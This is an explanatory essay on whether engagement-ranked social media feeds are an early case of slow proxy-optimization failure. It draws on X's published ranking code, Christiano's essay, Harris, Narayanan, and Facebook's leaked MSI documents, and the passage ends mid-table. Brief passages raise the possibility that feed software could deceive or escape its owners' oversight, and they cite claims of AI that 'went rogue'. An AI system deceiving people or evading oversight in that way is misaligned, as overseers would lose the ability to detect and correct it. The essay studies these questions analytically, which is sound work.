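# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as a precursor of proxy-optimization failure

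## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what slow failure means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as films on Netflix, products on Amazon, or posts on Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). On social media, it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees when they open the app. Most large platforms order the feed by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, reshares and watch time.

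Engagement is much easier to record than the value of a post to the person who sees it. It therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Some writers on AI risk regard feeds as a small, early case of slow failure, which is a gradual loss of human control as ever stronger optimization of proxies displaces what people intended. Others regard them as an ordinary business problem that society notices and corrects, or doubt that we can learn much from them about more capable AI. The dispute is partly about people and institutions and partly about what the software computes, which is simpler than its reputation suggests.

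Social media platforms adopted recommender systems only in the 2010s, although Amazon had a large-scale one in the late 1990s and Netflix had one in 2000. This history comes from *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Before the platforms adopted these systems, users mostly had a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predictive ranking. Twitter stayed close to that model until 2016. The problem with chronological feeds was the number of posts. Instagram reported that by 2016, just before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

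Platforms rank by engagement because it gives them feedback on every post. A company may want advertising revenue, users who keep coming back, and perhaps a healthier public debate. But as Narayanan points out, none of these goals helps software decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, because nobody can trace one such choice to its long-run effect. Engagement may not track the company's long-run interests, and the company's interests may not track those of its users. These two gaps are easy to confuse. A platform has a commercial reason to close the first, but the second can stay open even when the business is doing well.

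### One post's path through the system

X has published more of its ranking code than its large competitors, so it is the best worked example. In a November 2026 audit, Bekavac and Mayer of the University of St. Gallen examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in September 2025. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards to the components that feed it. To show how the parts fit together, they traced how a reply by an author who pays for X's blue checkmark is scored for a viewer who does not follow that author.

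The first stage is candidate selection. When the viewer opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. The reply in the example enters through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts by strangers. Making a careful prediction for every post on the platform would take far too long, so the software first narrows the field with a quick, rough search and makes careful predictions only for the posts that remain.

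Next, fixed rules filter out duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts the viewer has already seen. The software then attaches information to each remaining post: whether the author has a checkmark, how closely the post matches the viewer's known interests and, if X has switched the feature on, labels from Grok, X's language model.

A prediction model then estimates the probability that this viewer will engage with the post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. By default, it then multiplies the example post's score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the account and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the score. A second round of filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, a mixing stage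 combines the ranked posts with advertisements, suggestions of accounts to follow and other modules, about twenty in all.

The ranking depends mostly on the prediction step. In Narayanan's simplified account, the system predicts how a viewer will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. A common method represents every user and every post as a list of numbers, which training adjusts until users and the posts they engage with end up close together. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the classic version, in which the predicted score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Training on behavioural data might produce an entry that separates comedies from dramas, even though nobody specified that distinction. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends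 an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

Engagement-ranked feeds predict poorly whether a user will engage with any single post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But slightly better predictions, repeated across billions of posts, still shift a great deal of attention.

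### The score

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by a weighted sum of the predicted chances of each kind of engagement:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose two posts are candidates for the top of a feed that gives each like a weight of 1 and each reply a weight of 10 (these numbers are invented).

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
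| Provocative | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.64 |

The provocative post appears first, although the viewer is more than twice as likely to like the informative one. This order depends on the weights as well as the predictions. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the informative post would appear first, with a score of 0.11 against 0.10, and the two would tie at a reply weight of 1.2. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which behaviour counts as success, and a modest change to them can reverse the order of two posts even if the model and the user stay the same.

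The code that X released for its 2025 system shows which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not which of them it rewards. Bekavac and Mayer identified 13 places where the running code depends on something missing from the release, including the prediction model and the values of all 30 ranking weights. The public code sets every weight to zero, and X supplies the real values at runtime.

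X has since published a rewritten system, in January 2026, which the audit does not cover. In August it released the ranking code and the filters behind the feed, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. X describes the new model as a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) based on Grok, and the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a developer's reading of the August code, lists about sixty predictions and gives some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for reporting the post. The weight for a reply is thus ten times the weight for a like, as in the invented example.

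The weights multiply the predicted chance that a given viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably.

Critics of feeds sometimes underestimate the negative weights. With the August weights, the informative post scores 0.10 and the provocative one 0.32. But the formula also includes the predicted chance that the viewer will tap "not interested". *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a close follower of X's releases, lists the August weight for that response as −43.2. If the model gave the provocative post a chance of that response only about half a percentage point higher than the informative post's, the order would flip. Whether engagement-based ranking favours provocation therefore depends on how people behave. It does so when they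 reply to provocative posts and seldom reject them. The weights also change, and by early December the one for "not interested" was −55.72.

Factors other than engagement also affect the score. In the 2023 version of the code, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release no longer applies these boosts, though the checkmark is still an input to the prediction model, and nobody outside X can measure its effect. These details come from published code, which may not match what the company runs.

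Other platforms differ mainly in what they count. Facebook's score from 2018 was also a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects the user to watch. Narayanan thinks the similarities between platforms far outweigh the differences.

One feature of the process complicates everything that engagement data might tell us. The posts that a system shows determine which reactions it can record, and those reactions become training data for its next predictions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe two of the distortions that follow. Users cannot engage with what they never see, so a missing click may reflect missing exposure, and posts near the top of a feed attract attention partly because they are near the top. A record of what people clicked is always, to some extent, a record of what the platform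 put in front of them. (Most production systems predict the immediate response; training on users' behaviour over weeks or months is a separate matter.)

### What people want, and how platforms test for it

Someone scrolling through TikTok swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, which they enjoy at the time but later regret watching. This example, from Narayanan, helps distinguish three meanings of "preference". A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, here the angry video. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked, for instance in an in-feed survey. An endorsed preference is what they want on reflection. Nobody can observe it directly, and stated preferences are imperfect evidence of it because people give hasty answers or answers that make them look good.

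Platforms lean towards revealed preferences for a practical reason. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-ups or survey responses because there were orders of magnitude more views to learn from. That is a sound engineering argument, but it also means that the most abundant signal is the one users give with the least thought.

Companies rely on A/B tests to decide whether a change to the feed is an improvement. They give the new version to a random group of users and compare, say, the share who open the app on a given day with the share among everyone else. This can catch a feed that grips people for an hour but leaves them feeling bad enough to stay away the next day. Slower effects are harder to catch. If a user concludes after six months that the app has done nothing for them, the platform has made many changes in the meantime and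 usually cannot tell which was responsible. Companies do run a few long tests, and Facebook learned from one that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

A/B tests do not measure harm to society at large. They rely on the assumption that one user's experience does not depend on which version another user gets. If a ranking change made politics nastier, it would do so for both groups, and the comparison could show no difference between them. So a company can test diligently and act on every result without measuring the harms its critics care about most.

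Independent researchers often report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. If scores on a well-being questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is one point, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Whether an effect of this size counts as small depends on how many people it affects.

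### Slow failure in five steps

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential statement of the fear that proxies might do lasting damage to a whole society. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that suddenly seizes power. The first part of the essay, "You get what you measure", contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether he should. Someone who wants to persuade Bob can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is of little use for helping him decide, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has succeeded.

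1. People and machines get better at pursuing easily measured goals than at pursuing others. The imbalance already exists, and machine learning widens it by searching through huge numbers of strategies for whatever raises the measured number.
2. Proxies come apart from the aims behind them. Profit is a fair measure of what a company does for its customers until the best remaining ways to raise it are manipulating those customers and capturing regulators.
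3. For a while, people cope. They recognize the problem, improve the proxy and impose ad hoc restrictions on the worst abuses.
4. The system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair directly. The patching itself turns into trial and error, and so it too pursues some easily measured target.
5. Large attempts at repair meet opposition from what people have built, which Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

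The essay's second part is about a different danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The comparison with feeds does not depend on it.

Christiano's examples are corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislation. Advisers eventually manipulate investors into believing that their money has changed something. Police forces raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano does not mention recommender systems, but other people argue that the five steps apply to them.

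The fourth and fifth steps matter most to that argument because they describe a loss of control, in which the means of correction degrade along with the thing that needs correcting. A sales target that rewards staff for signing up customers who soon cancel would go through the first three steps, but a competent manager would fix it. The comparison therefore needs evidence that repair is becoming harder, as well as evidence that engagement is a bad measure of what users want.

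This is hard to test. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and he thinks the early stages would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying against the public interest. Informed people would disagree in good faith about whether the situation was good or bad, and many would be getting richer. Slow failure could look much like an ordinary, fixable problem for years, so expert disagreement about social media is weak evidence either way.

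## The case that feeds are an early instance of slow failure

In 2019, the year of Christiano's essay, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that improving recommender systems was one of the best causes a computer scientist could take up. They described it as a problem of alignment, which is AI researchers' term for getting a system to pursue what people want from it. Popular feeds maximize clicks, time spent and daily users, which Vendrov and Nixon called "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power were being used to raise those numbers.

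An aligned recommender system, in their account, would aim for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate, which is close to an endorsed preference. Users might tell the system they want to get fitter or see more of their friends, and it would adjust its recommendations to match. Or it might send them a monthly summary of how they divided their time between politics, sport and entertainment, and let them set a different division.

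Vendrov and Nixon chose feeds mainly because researchers could learn from them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Aligning either one requires software that can learn people's values from ordinary language, explain its choices and withstand manipulation. Intelligence agencies already try to manipulate feeds, and because feeds have billions of users, researchers would soon find out which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for AGI.

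They also estimated the direct harm to users. People spent at least 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook and YouTube, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. If aligned systems made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

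The original post also blamed feeds for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021 the two added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument hardly depended on it. That seems right for their argument, since feeds can be a good place to practise alignment even if they do little damage. But feeds can hardly be an early case of slow failure unless something of value is being lost.

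Vendrov and Nixon did not predict slow failure either. They asked why companies had not already aligned their feeds, given how much users would presumably like the result. They answered that the research was difficult and would also benefit competitors who had not paid for it. They expected heavy investment once someone showed that aligned systems were practical and profitable. Under this model, aligned recommender systems were "inevitable", and outside researchers could only bring them forward by a few years. They gave about a 30% chance that the model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis.

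### Altman, Harris and the fear of undetected failure

The best-known slogan for the idea comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs" in a Twitter post no later than May 2025. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay dated June 10, wrote that feeds understand people's short-term preferences very well and keep them scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". In this account, short-term preferences are the proxy, and optimizing for them displaces long-term ones. Altman did not say that the damage is hard to undo, and in the same essay he described society as resilient and quick to adapt. His remark therefore supports only part of the case for slow failure, although it comes from someone who builds much more capable systems.

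Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and helped make the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, goes much further. In "The AI Dilemma", a talk given with co-founder Aza Raskin shortly before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. That contact was with AI that curates, choosing which video to show next, while the second is with generative models, which create content. Harris said that "humanity lost" in the first contact. In his account, engineers set out to maximize engagement, which seemed innocuous, and the results included addiction, polarization, shortened attention spans and the breakdown of democracy.

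Harris presents these harms as established, though researchers still dispute several of them. The talk is more distinctive in explaining why nobody has repaired the damage. Companies compete for attention, and no single company can stop the race. Other parts of life have also come to depend on the platforms. Teenagers without a Snapchat or Instagram account are excluded, journalists need Twitter to promote their work, and election campaigns run through the feeds. Harris calls this dependence "entanglement" and regards it as the reason regulation is now so hard. Raskin compares treating addiction, disinformation and mental health as separate problems to playing whack-a-mole.

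Some people concerned with AI safety have a different worry, that a feed's ranking software could become dangerous without the small, alarming failures that would normally prompt someone to act. Very few companies can invest in ranking on Facebook's scale, so a handful of firms will own the most capable systems. Facebook's software has a huge range of possible actions, since it can show any post to any of some three billion people, and the company has reason to maximize the time they spend over years rather than minutes. If the software began to fail or deceive, outsiders would struggle to notice, especially if the company was not looking.

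If failures in feeds are hard to see, people may learn little from them in time, which would make feeds less useful as a warning. But the difficulty is relevant to repair, because people can't repair failures they haven't noticed.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, these views yield an argument that none of these writers sets out in full, although Harris comes close:

1. Feeds optimize a proxy, engagement.
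2. The proxy departs from what users endorse.
3. The departure does real harm.
4. Optimization pressure deepens the departure, because the software plans ahead or changes its users.
5. Repair is slow, and people and institutions with a stake in the present system resist it.
6. More capable systems would repeat the pattern with higher stakes.

Few dispute that feeds optimize for engagement, since platforms describe their ranking this way themselves. The best explanation of why engagement differs from the preferences users endorse comes from Kristina Lerman's *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). Lerman argues that people have both fast, emotional reactions to posts and slower, reflective ones. The fast reactions are more frequent, more alike from person to person and easier to predict, so a model trained to predict behaviour will mostly capture those.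 If Lerman is right, the gap between engagement and endorsed preference is a bias rather than noise, and collecting more of the same data will not close it.

"Real harm" in the third premise can mean that people are worse off than they would be without the feed, as Harris believes, or only that they are worse off than they would be with a better feed, which is what Vendrov and Nixon's 1% represents. An evening of moderately enjoyable videos could be harmless in the first sense and a loss in the second. The second reading is easier to defend, but it makes feeds a less alarming precedent, because almost any product could be better than it is.

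The fourth premise, the most dramatic, has two parts. One is the suspicion that feeds give up a click today to build a habit by next month, and the other is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that feeds make users more predictable. Both are technical claims that could turn out false. Even if the software only predicts a user's next response and leaves their tastes alone, the feed would still favour the provocative post over the informative one, and the platform would still have little reason to change that. This leaves a weaker version of the argument, in which a harmful gap persists because nobody with the power to close it has enough reason to.

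The gap might widen even if the system does no planning and users' tastes stay the same. A model that gets better at predicting replies will find more of the posts that provoke them, which is why Lerman thinks greater accuracy may make matters worse when the objective is wrong. Feedback can also widen the gap. In an experiment Lerman cites, ranking songs by earlier downloads made popularity a poor guide to quality.

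The argument needs the fifth premise because if companies or governments can correct the measure once they see the problem, feeds are like a badly designed sales target that a competent manager replaces. The argument must also identify a more specific source of resistance to correction than inertia. Harris attributes the resistance to competition and to everyone's dependence on the platforms. Lerman adds a technical obstacle. Some of what people want to protect, such as a diversity of views, depends on the feedback loop between users and software, so a company cannot secure it by adding another term to the score. Lerman would limit optimization itself.

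OpenAI's short-lived social app Sora illustrates the difficulty on a small scale. When OpenAI launched the feed of AI-generated videos in autumn 2025, Altman warned that it could end with "us all being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains software by rewarding results.) He promised that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had improved their lives. If they did not, OpenAI would change the app, and withdraw it if the changes failed. The essay *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* questioned what the software would train on, since users' verdicts on the past six months would arrive too late to guide it and the company would again be steering by short-term numbers. The essay also recalled that Elon Musk had once wanted Twitter to maximize "unregretted user minutes", and that the word "unregretted" later disappeared.

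OpenAI shut Sora down within months, as 404 Media's *Disney's OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* reported, so the promise was not tested for long. The episode suggests that an owner who publicly accepts the first two premises may still lack a usable substitute for engagement, but it cannot show that repair is impossible.

The sixth premise makes the argument about social media a warning about AI. It could be false, perhaps because later systems get better training signals, and feeds could still be a case of slow failure. Harris believes it because the earlier problem remains unsolved. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality*, Harris expects the new technology to magnify the old harms "10 times, 100 times, 1,000 times more", figures meant for emphasis, not as estimates. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) gives a more careful reason. People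 now use generative AI for thinking, learning, creative work and emotional support, so a system that pleases them in each conversation could gradually weaken abilities and relationships that a video feed barely affects. That raises the stakes, but whether the pattern would repeat depends on how companies train the new systems, which the history of feeds does not determine.

### Misaligned with whom?

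People who call feeds misaligned may mean that the feeds fail their users, harm society, or are no longer under their owners' control. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Altman's complaint concerns users, who keep scrolling against their long-term preferences. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) explains how harm to users differs from harm to society. A score made of clicks and session length leaves out users' health in later years because it covers only a short period. It also leaves out the welfare of people who never open the app but live with the misinformation and polarization it spreads. By measuring how users feel a year later, a company could fix the first omission but not the second.

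In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagines a feed that matches each user's true preferences. It might be so good that people spend too much time on it and make fewer friends, which could be bad for everyone collectively. Conversely, a feed might waste its users' evenings without making politics any worse.

Neither kind of failure implies that the owners have lost control. Mowshowitz thinks that feeds are "clearly aligned to the companies in question" and that everyone knows both how to serve users better and why companies choose not to. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to Altman's example for a related reason. Lifland's greatest fear is that nobody will be able to align a superintelligent system with any goal, and a feed that reliably maximizes what its owner chose is a poor illustration of that. A discussion on the forum LessWrong,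 *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, centered on whether a feed built for profit counts as misaligned or is doing what anyone should expect. One participant called capitalism itself a misaligned optimizer that is still made of people, and worried about the day when it is made mostly of AI and there is no reason to keep paying humans.

Loss of control in the full sense would require a system to escape its owners' control. Harris has sometimes claimed that this happened with social media, calling the AI behind it "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue" in a later interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post. The evidence does not support that wording. X changes its ranking weights as it sees fit, and nothing in the code suggests that the software can resist. In 2023, Harris himself said that engineers asked for engagement and got it, with consequences nobody had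 intended. Such consequences can do great damage even when the owners remain in control.

A more defensible version of the claim is that owners control the software but not the competition. A company that stopped chasing engagement might lose its users to one that continued, so none feels able to change course. This is much closer to Christiano's fifth step than a rogue machine is, and it makes the case depend on economics and politics. Carrigan (2023), in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, criticized Harris and Raskin for discussing the race between companies without the political economy of technology. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a law that bound all the competitors could in principle end a race between companies, but it would not make software controllable again if its owners had lost control of it.

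## The case that feeds are an ordinary and correctable problem

People reject the comparison with slow failure for two different reasons. Some think the harm is small, exaggerated or not caused by the algorithm. Others accept the harm but see feeds as a familiar kind of product, like cigarettes or casino gambling, that companies knowingly sell for profit despite its bad side effects and that society can tax or regulate. Evidence for one view can be evidence against the other. For example, if leaving Facebook made most people much happier, the first group would be wrong and the comparison with tobacco would look stronger.

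### Doubts about the evidence

In 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their post conceding that the evidence of harm was weak. They were responding to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had checked the four links behind their paragraph on harms. Two led to news articles, which Shah gave almost no weight. A third led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, which was, if anything, about how people use the site to maintain relationships. The last led to a paper on phones and reduced cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommender systems for that when email could as easily be the cause.

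Shah was also unimpressed by a long podcast interview with Tristan Harris. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has bad outcomes despite having no recommender system, which suggests that ranking may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and treated this as support for the case against ranking. He also took the platforms' reforms as proof that the critics were right. Shah replied that companies under enough public pressure will change things whether or not the problem is serious.

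Shah concluded that nobody knew whether feeds were harmful, and thought that plausible stories about technologies used by billions of people are little better than guesses. A fix for an unidentified problem may make things worse. For instance, if a feed let people ask in plain language for what they wanted, some would ask for examples of how awful their political opponents are.

The sceptics now have better data, at least on politics. The philosopher Dan Williams points out in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* (2025) that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2016 it rose most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. One study followed twelve wealthy countries over four decades and found that hostility towards opposing parties fell in half of them. When researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook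 and Instagram feeds around the 2020 election, they detected no meaningful change in political attitudes.

Williams is moderately confident that social media is not the main reason Americans have trouble agreeing on facts, but accepts that platforms may amplify fringe voices and help radicalize some people. The comparison between age groups would miss any effect that reached older people through politicians and journalists who had adapted to the feed. The argument also doesn't cover harms outside politics, such as evenings that users regret spending on a feed.

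Another sceptical explanation is that global reach makes rare bad behaviour visible, which Shah found more convincing than most of the case against feeds. People used to see the worst conduct of thousands of others and now see the worst of hundreds of millions, so the world can look nastier even if nobody has changed. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies, with 1,090 participants, that tested part of this idea. On average, participants guessed that about 41% of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment in an 18-month period. The true figure was 3%, but those accounts produced a third of all content on the site, toxic or not. Participants in the first study guessed that share almost correctly, so people may see roughly how much toxic accounts post but attribute it to far too many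 users.

The size of the error depends on a strict definition of toxicity. Under the loosest threshold that Lee and colleagues tried, a third of accounts had posted something toxic, much closer to the guesses.

This finding only partly supports the sceptics, because the mistaken impression itself does some harm. Participants who learned the real numbers felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens, although they became no less cynical about people in general. Ranking may contribute to the mistake by amplifying negative posts. But people who spent more time on social media did not misjudge Reddit noticeably more than others, which would be surprising if exposure to feeds were the main cause.

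### Ranking as one cause among several

Narayanan offers a more general reason not to blame the algorithm alone. Social media platforms are complex systems, in which the behaviour of the whole does not follow simply from the behaviour of the parts, just as a new road can slow down traffic across a whole network. Users, creators and designers keep adapting to the results of each other's actions. Narayanan therefore attributes negativity on Twitter to the interaction between users and the algorithm, rather than choosing between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity".

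In such a system, a small change can have a very large effect or hardly any. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would notice it. A 10% reduction hardly affected the post's reach, while a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. The exact numbers come from a toy model, but they show why nobody can predict a ranking change's effect from its size. Chronological feeds also favour people who already have large audiences, and luck still largely determines which posts go viral, so these feeds aren't a neutral baseline.

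Narayanan is still critical of the platforms. He thinks that many of the familiar problems of social media follow fairly directly from optimizing for engagement, and that feeds weaken institutions such as science and journalism by rewarding qualities unrelated to accuracy or fairness. The complexity of ranking systems also weakens the case that the problem is easy to correct. Narayanan believes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their own ranking systems, which is close to Christiano's fourth step, where the system becomes too complex to repair by reasoning about it.

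"Ordinary" and "correctable" are therefore separate claims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explain that "normal" does not mean predictable. Cars and social media both had social effects that nobody foresaw.

### The argument from revealed preference

A simpler defence of ranked feeds is that people wanted them and still choose them. Users can delete the app, and on some platforms they can switch to a chronological feed, yet billions keep using the ranked one. According to Techdirt, people in the 2000s complained of information overload and longed for software that would find what they wanted to see.

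Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* adds that television networks and amusement parks also try to keep people engaged and coming back. Earlier generations had similar panics about comic books, rock music and Dungeons & Dragons. The article also cites the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, who suspect that critics like to blame YouTube's algorithm because the remedy would then be easy, since Google could change it and accept lower profits. But if viewers want extreme videos, changing the algorithm will not end that demand.

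The strongest form of the argument is that anyone who wants to overrule a user's choice needs better evidence of what is good for that user than the user's own behaviour, and that an outsider's distaste for angry videos is not such evidence.

One reply is that people have limited self-control and may keep scrolling while wishing they could stop. Another is that they may be in a collective trap, staying on a platform only because everyone they know is there. Researchers can test both claims, but evidence about usage alone cannot settle them. In the 2020 experiments, for instance, people whom researchers switched to a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which would happen if the ranked feed were more enjoyable or if it were merely harder to put down.

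Revealed preference also provides no evidence about people who never made the choice. Narayanan notes that users who consume election misinformation may love it, regardless of how it affects their neighbours.

### A profitable product with side effects

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, because it falls on people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated. The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* adds the idea of an "internality", a cost that smokers impose on themselves when they want to quit but cannot. Cigarettes had both kinds of cost, and governments responded with taxes and restrictions on smoking. In Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising*, the economist Paul Romer likens digital advertising to pollution. A government can tax pollution without persuading factory owners to value clean air, and it could likewise act against harmful feeds before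 anyone had worked out how to describe human values to a computer.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) puts the argument in the language of AI alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others, and socially aligned if it also takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper illustrates the difference with two stories about Mark, who builds a recommender system to maximize engagement on a social network and learns that it increases political polarization. In one story, Mark is dismayed because the goal was too narrow and the system has done something he did not want, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the other, he learns the same thing and does not change course, so the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment.

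If Mark is dismayed, he needs a better objective, which is partly a technical problem, but if he is indifferent, he needs a reason to care, such as a law or a tax. Korinek and Balwit say a system fails socially only if people generally agree that society would have chosen differently. They do not want to eliminate every externality, since the benefits make some harmful side effects worth accepting.

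The comparison with tobacco may make feeds look easier to fix than they are. Axios' *Why Big Tech is harder to rein in than tobacco* (2021) points out that cigarette companies all sold roughly the same product year after year, while technology companies sell very different products and keep changing them. If a regulator bans one design, the harm may move to another.

### Did executives know and choose?

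Facebook is an unusually good test of which story about Mark Zuckerberg is closer to the truth, because its internal documents leaked. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family, and predicted that this would lead people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a less public motive found in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, and the company feared that users would eventually leave.

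The new measure rewarded comments and reshares, and Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get them. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. So far, the events fit the story of the dismayed Mark.

Staff then found a partial remedy, which was to reduce a boost for posts that the software predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts about civic matters and health. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But Stepanov wrote in her memo about the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff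 with MSI impact."

So Facebook seems to have failed in both ways. It first chose a measure that did not work as it had hoped, and once it knew this, it declined to accept the trade-offs of a broader repair. Facebook disputed that reading. "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety," said Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management (Fortune, 2021). The memo is one employee's account of one meeting, but it is hard to reconcile with Bickert's statement.

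The refusal partly supports the comparison with tobacco. Zuckerberg's condition meant judging the repair by the measure that had caused the trouble. Companies can see a repair's drawbacks in an A/B test within weeks, but the test can't detect most of the benefit to society. Even an executive who sincerely wanted to balance the two would tend to give the benefit too little weight. Narayanan accepts that profit explains part of the platforms' inaction, but thinks this difficulty in measuring the benefit explains some of it too.

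The view that deliberate choice rules out slow failure faces a further difficulty, because profit is one of Christiano's own examples of a proxy. His account therefore predicts that some companies will knowingly harm the public for profit. The two views differ over whether people outside the company can still correct it.

### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about the evidence, some of them sharper than others.

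| Evidence | Slow failure | Small harm, or not caused by ranking | Ordinary side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether users endorse what they engage with | Often not, and less so as predictions improve | Mostly yes | Often not, as with cigarettes |
| Results when people leave a platform or its feed changes | Real benefits, though perhaps only for society as a whole | Little or no benefit | Real benefits for users or for others |
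| What the software does | In the dramatic version, it plans ahead or changes users' tastes | Mostly predicts what people already want | Whatever its owner finds profitable |
| Repairs by companies | New measures go wrong in new ways | Little change in users' lives or in politics | Repairs work, but companies avoid the expensive ones |
| Laws that bind all competitors | The harm persists or returns in another form | Costs without much benefit | A lasting reduction in harm |

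Experiments on individual users are the best test of the sceptical view, but only for harms to the users themselves. Like A/B tests, they can miss harms that affect everyone, including the control group.

Such experiments do little to separate slow failure from an ordinary side effect, since feeds would cause real harm in either case. Evidence about repairs and laws is more useful. If a company adopted a better measure, or a government imposed one, and the harm fell and stayed down, the case for slow failure would be much weaker. The comparison with tobacco would be hard to defend if the harm kept returning in new forms under a well-enforced law that bound every competitor. Delay alone is weak evidence of slow failure, because governments also took decades to act against cigarettes.

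## Whether people endorse what they engage with

A feed full of angry posts may be what its users want, so it does not show that the software is overriding their wishes. They may have followed angry accounts on purpose, or they may like the angrier posts from the accounts they follow best and have no way of asking for more of them. Researchers can check the first possibility by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which reflects only whom the user follows. They can check the second only by asking people about individual posts.

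In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension covered the page and copied the first ten tweets that the ranking software had picked for that person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order, reporting which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also reported how partisan it was, whether the author was hostile to the other side (the "out-group"), and how it left them feeling about each side.

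The table gives the average difference between the two feeds, in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
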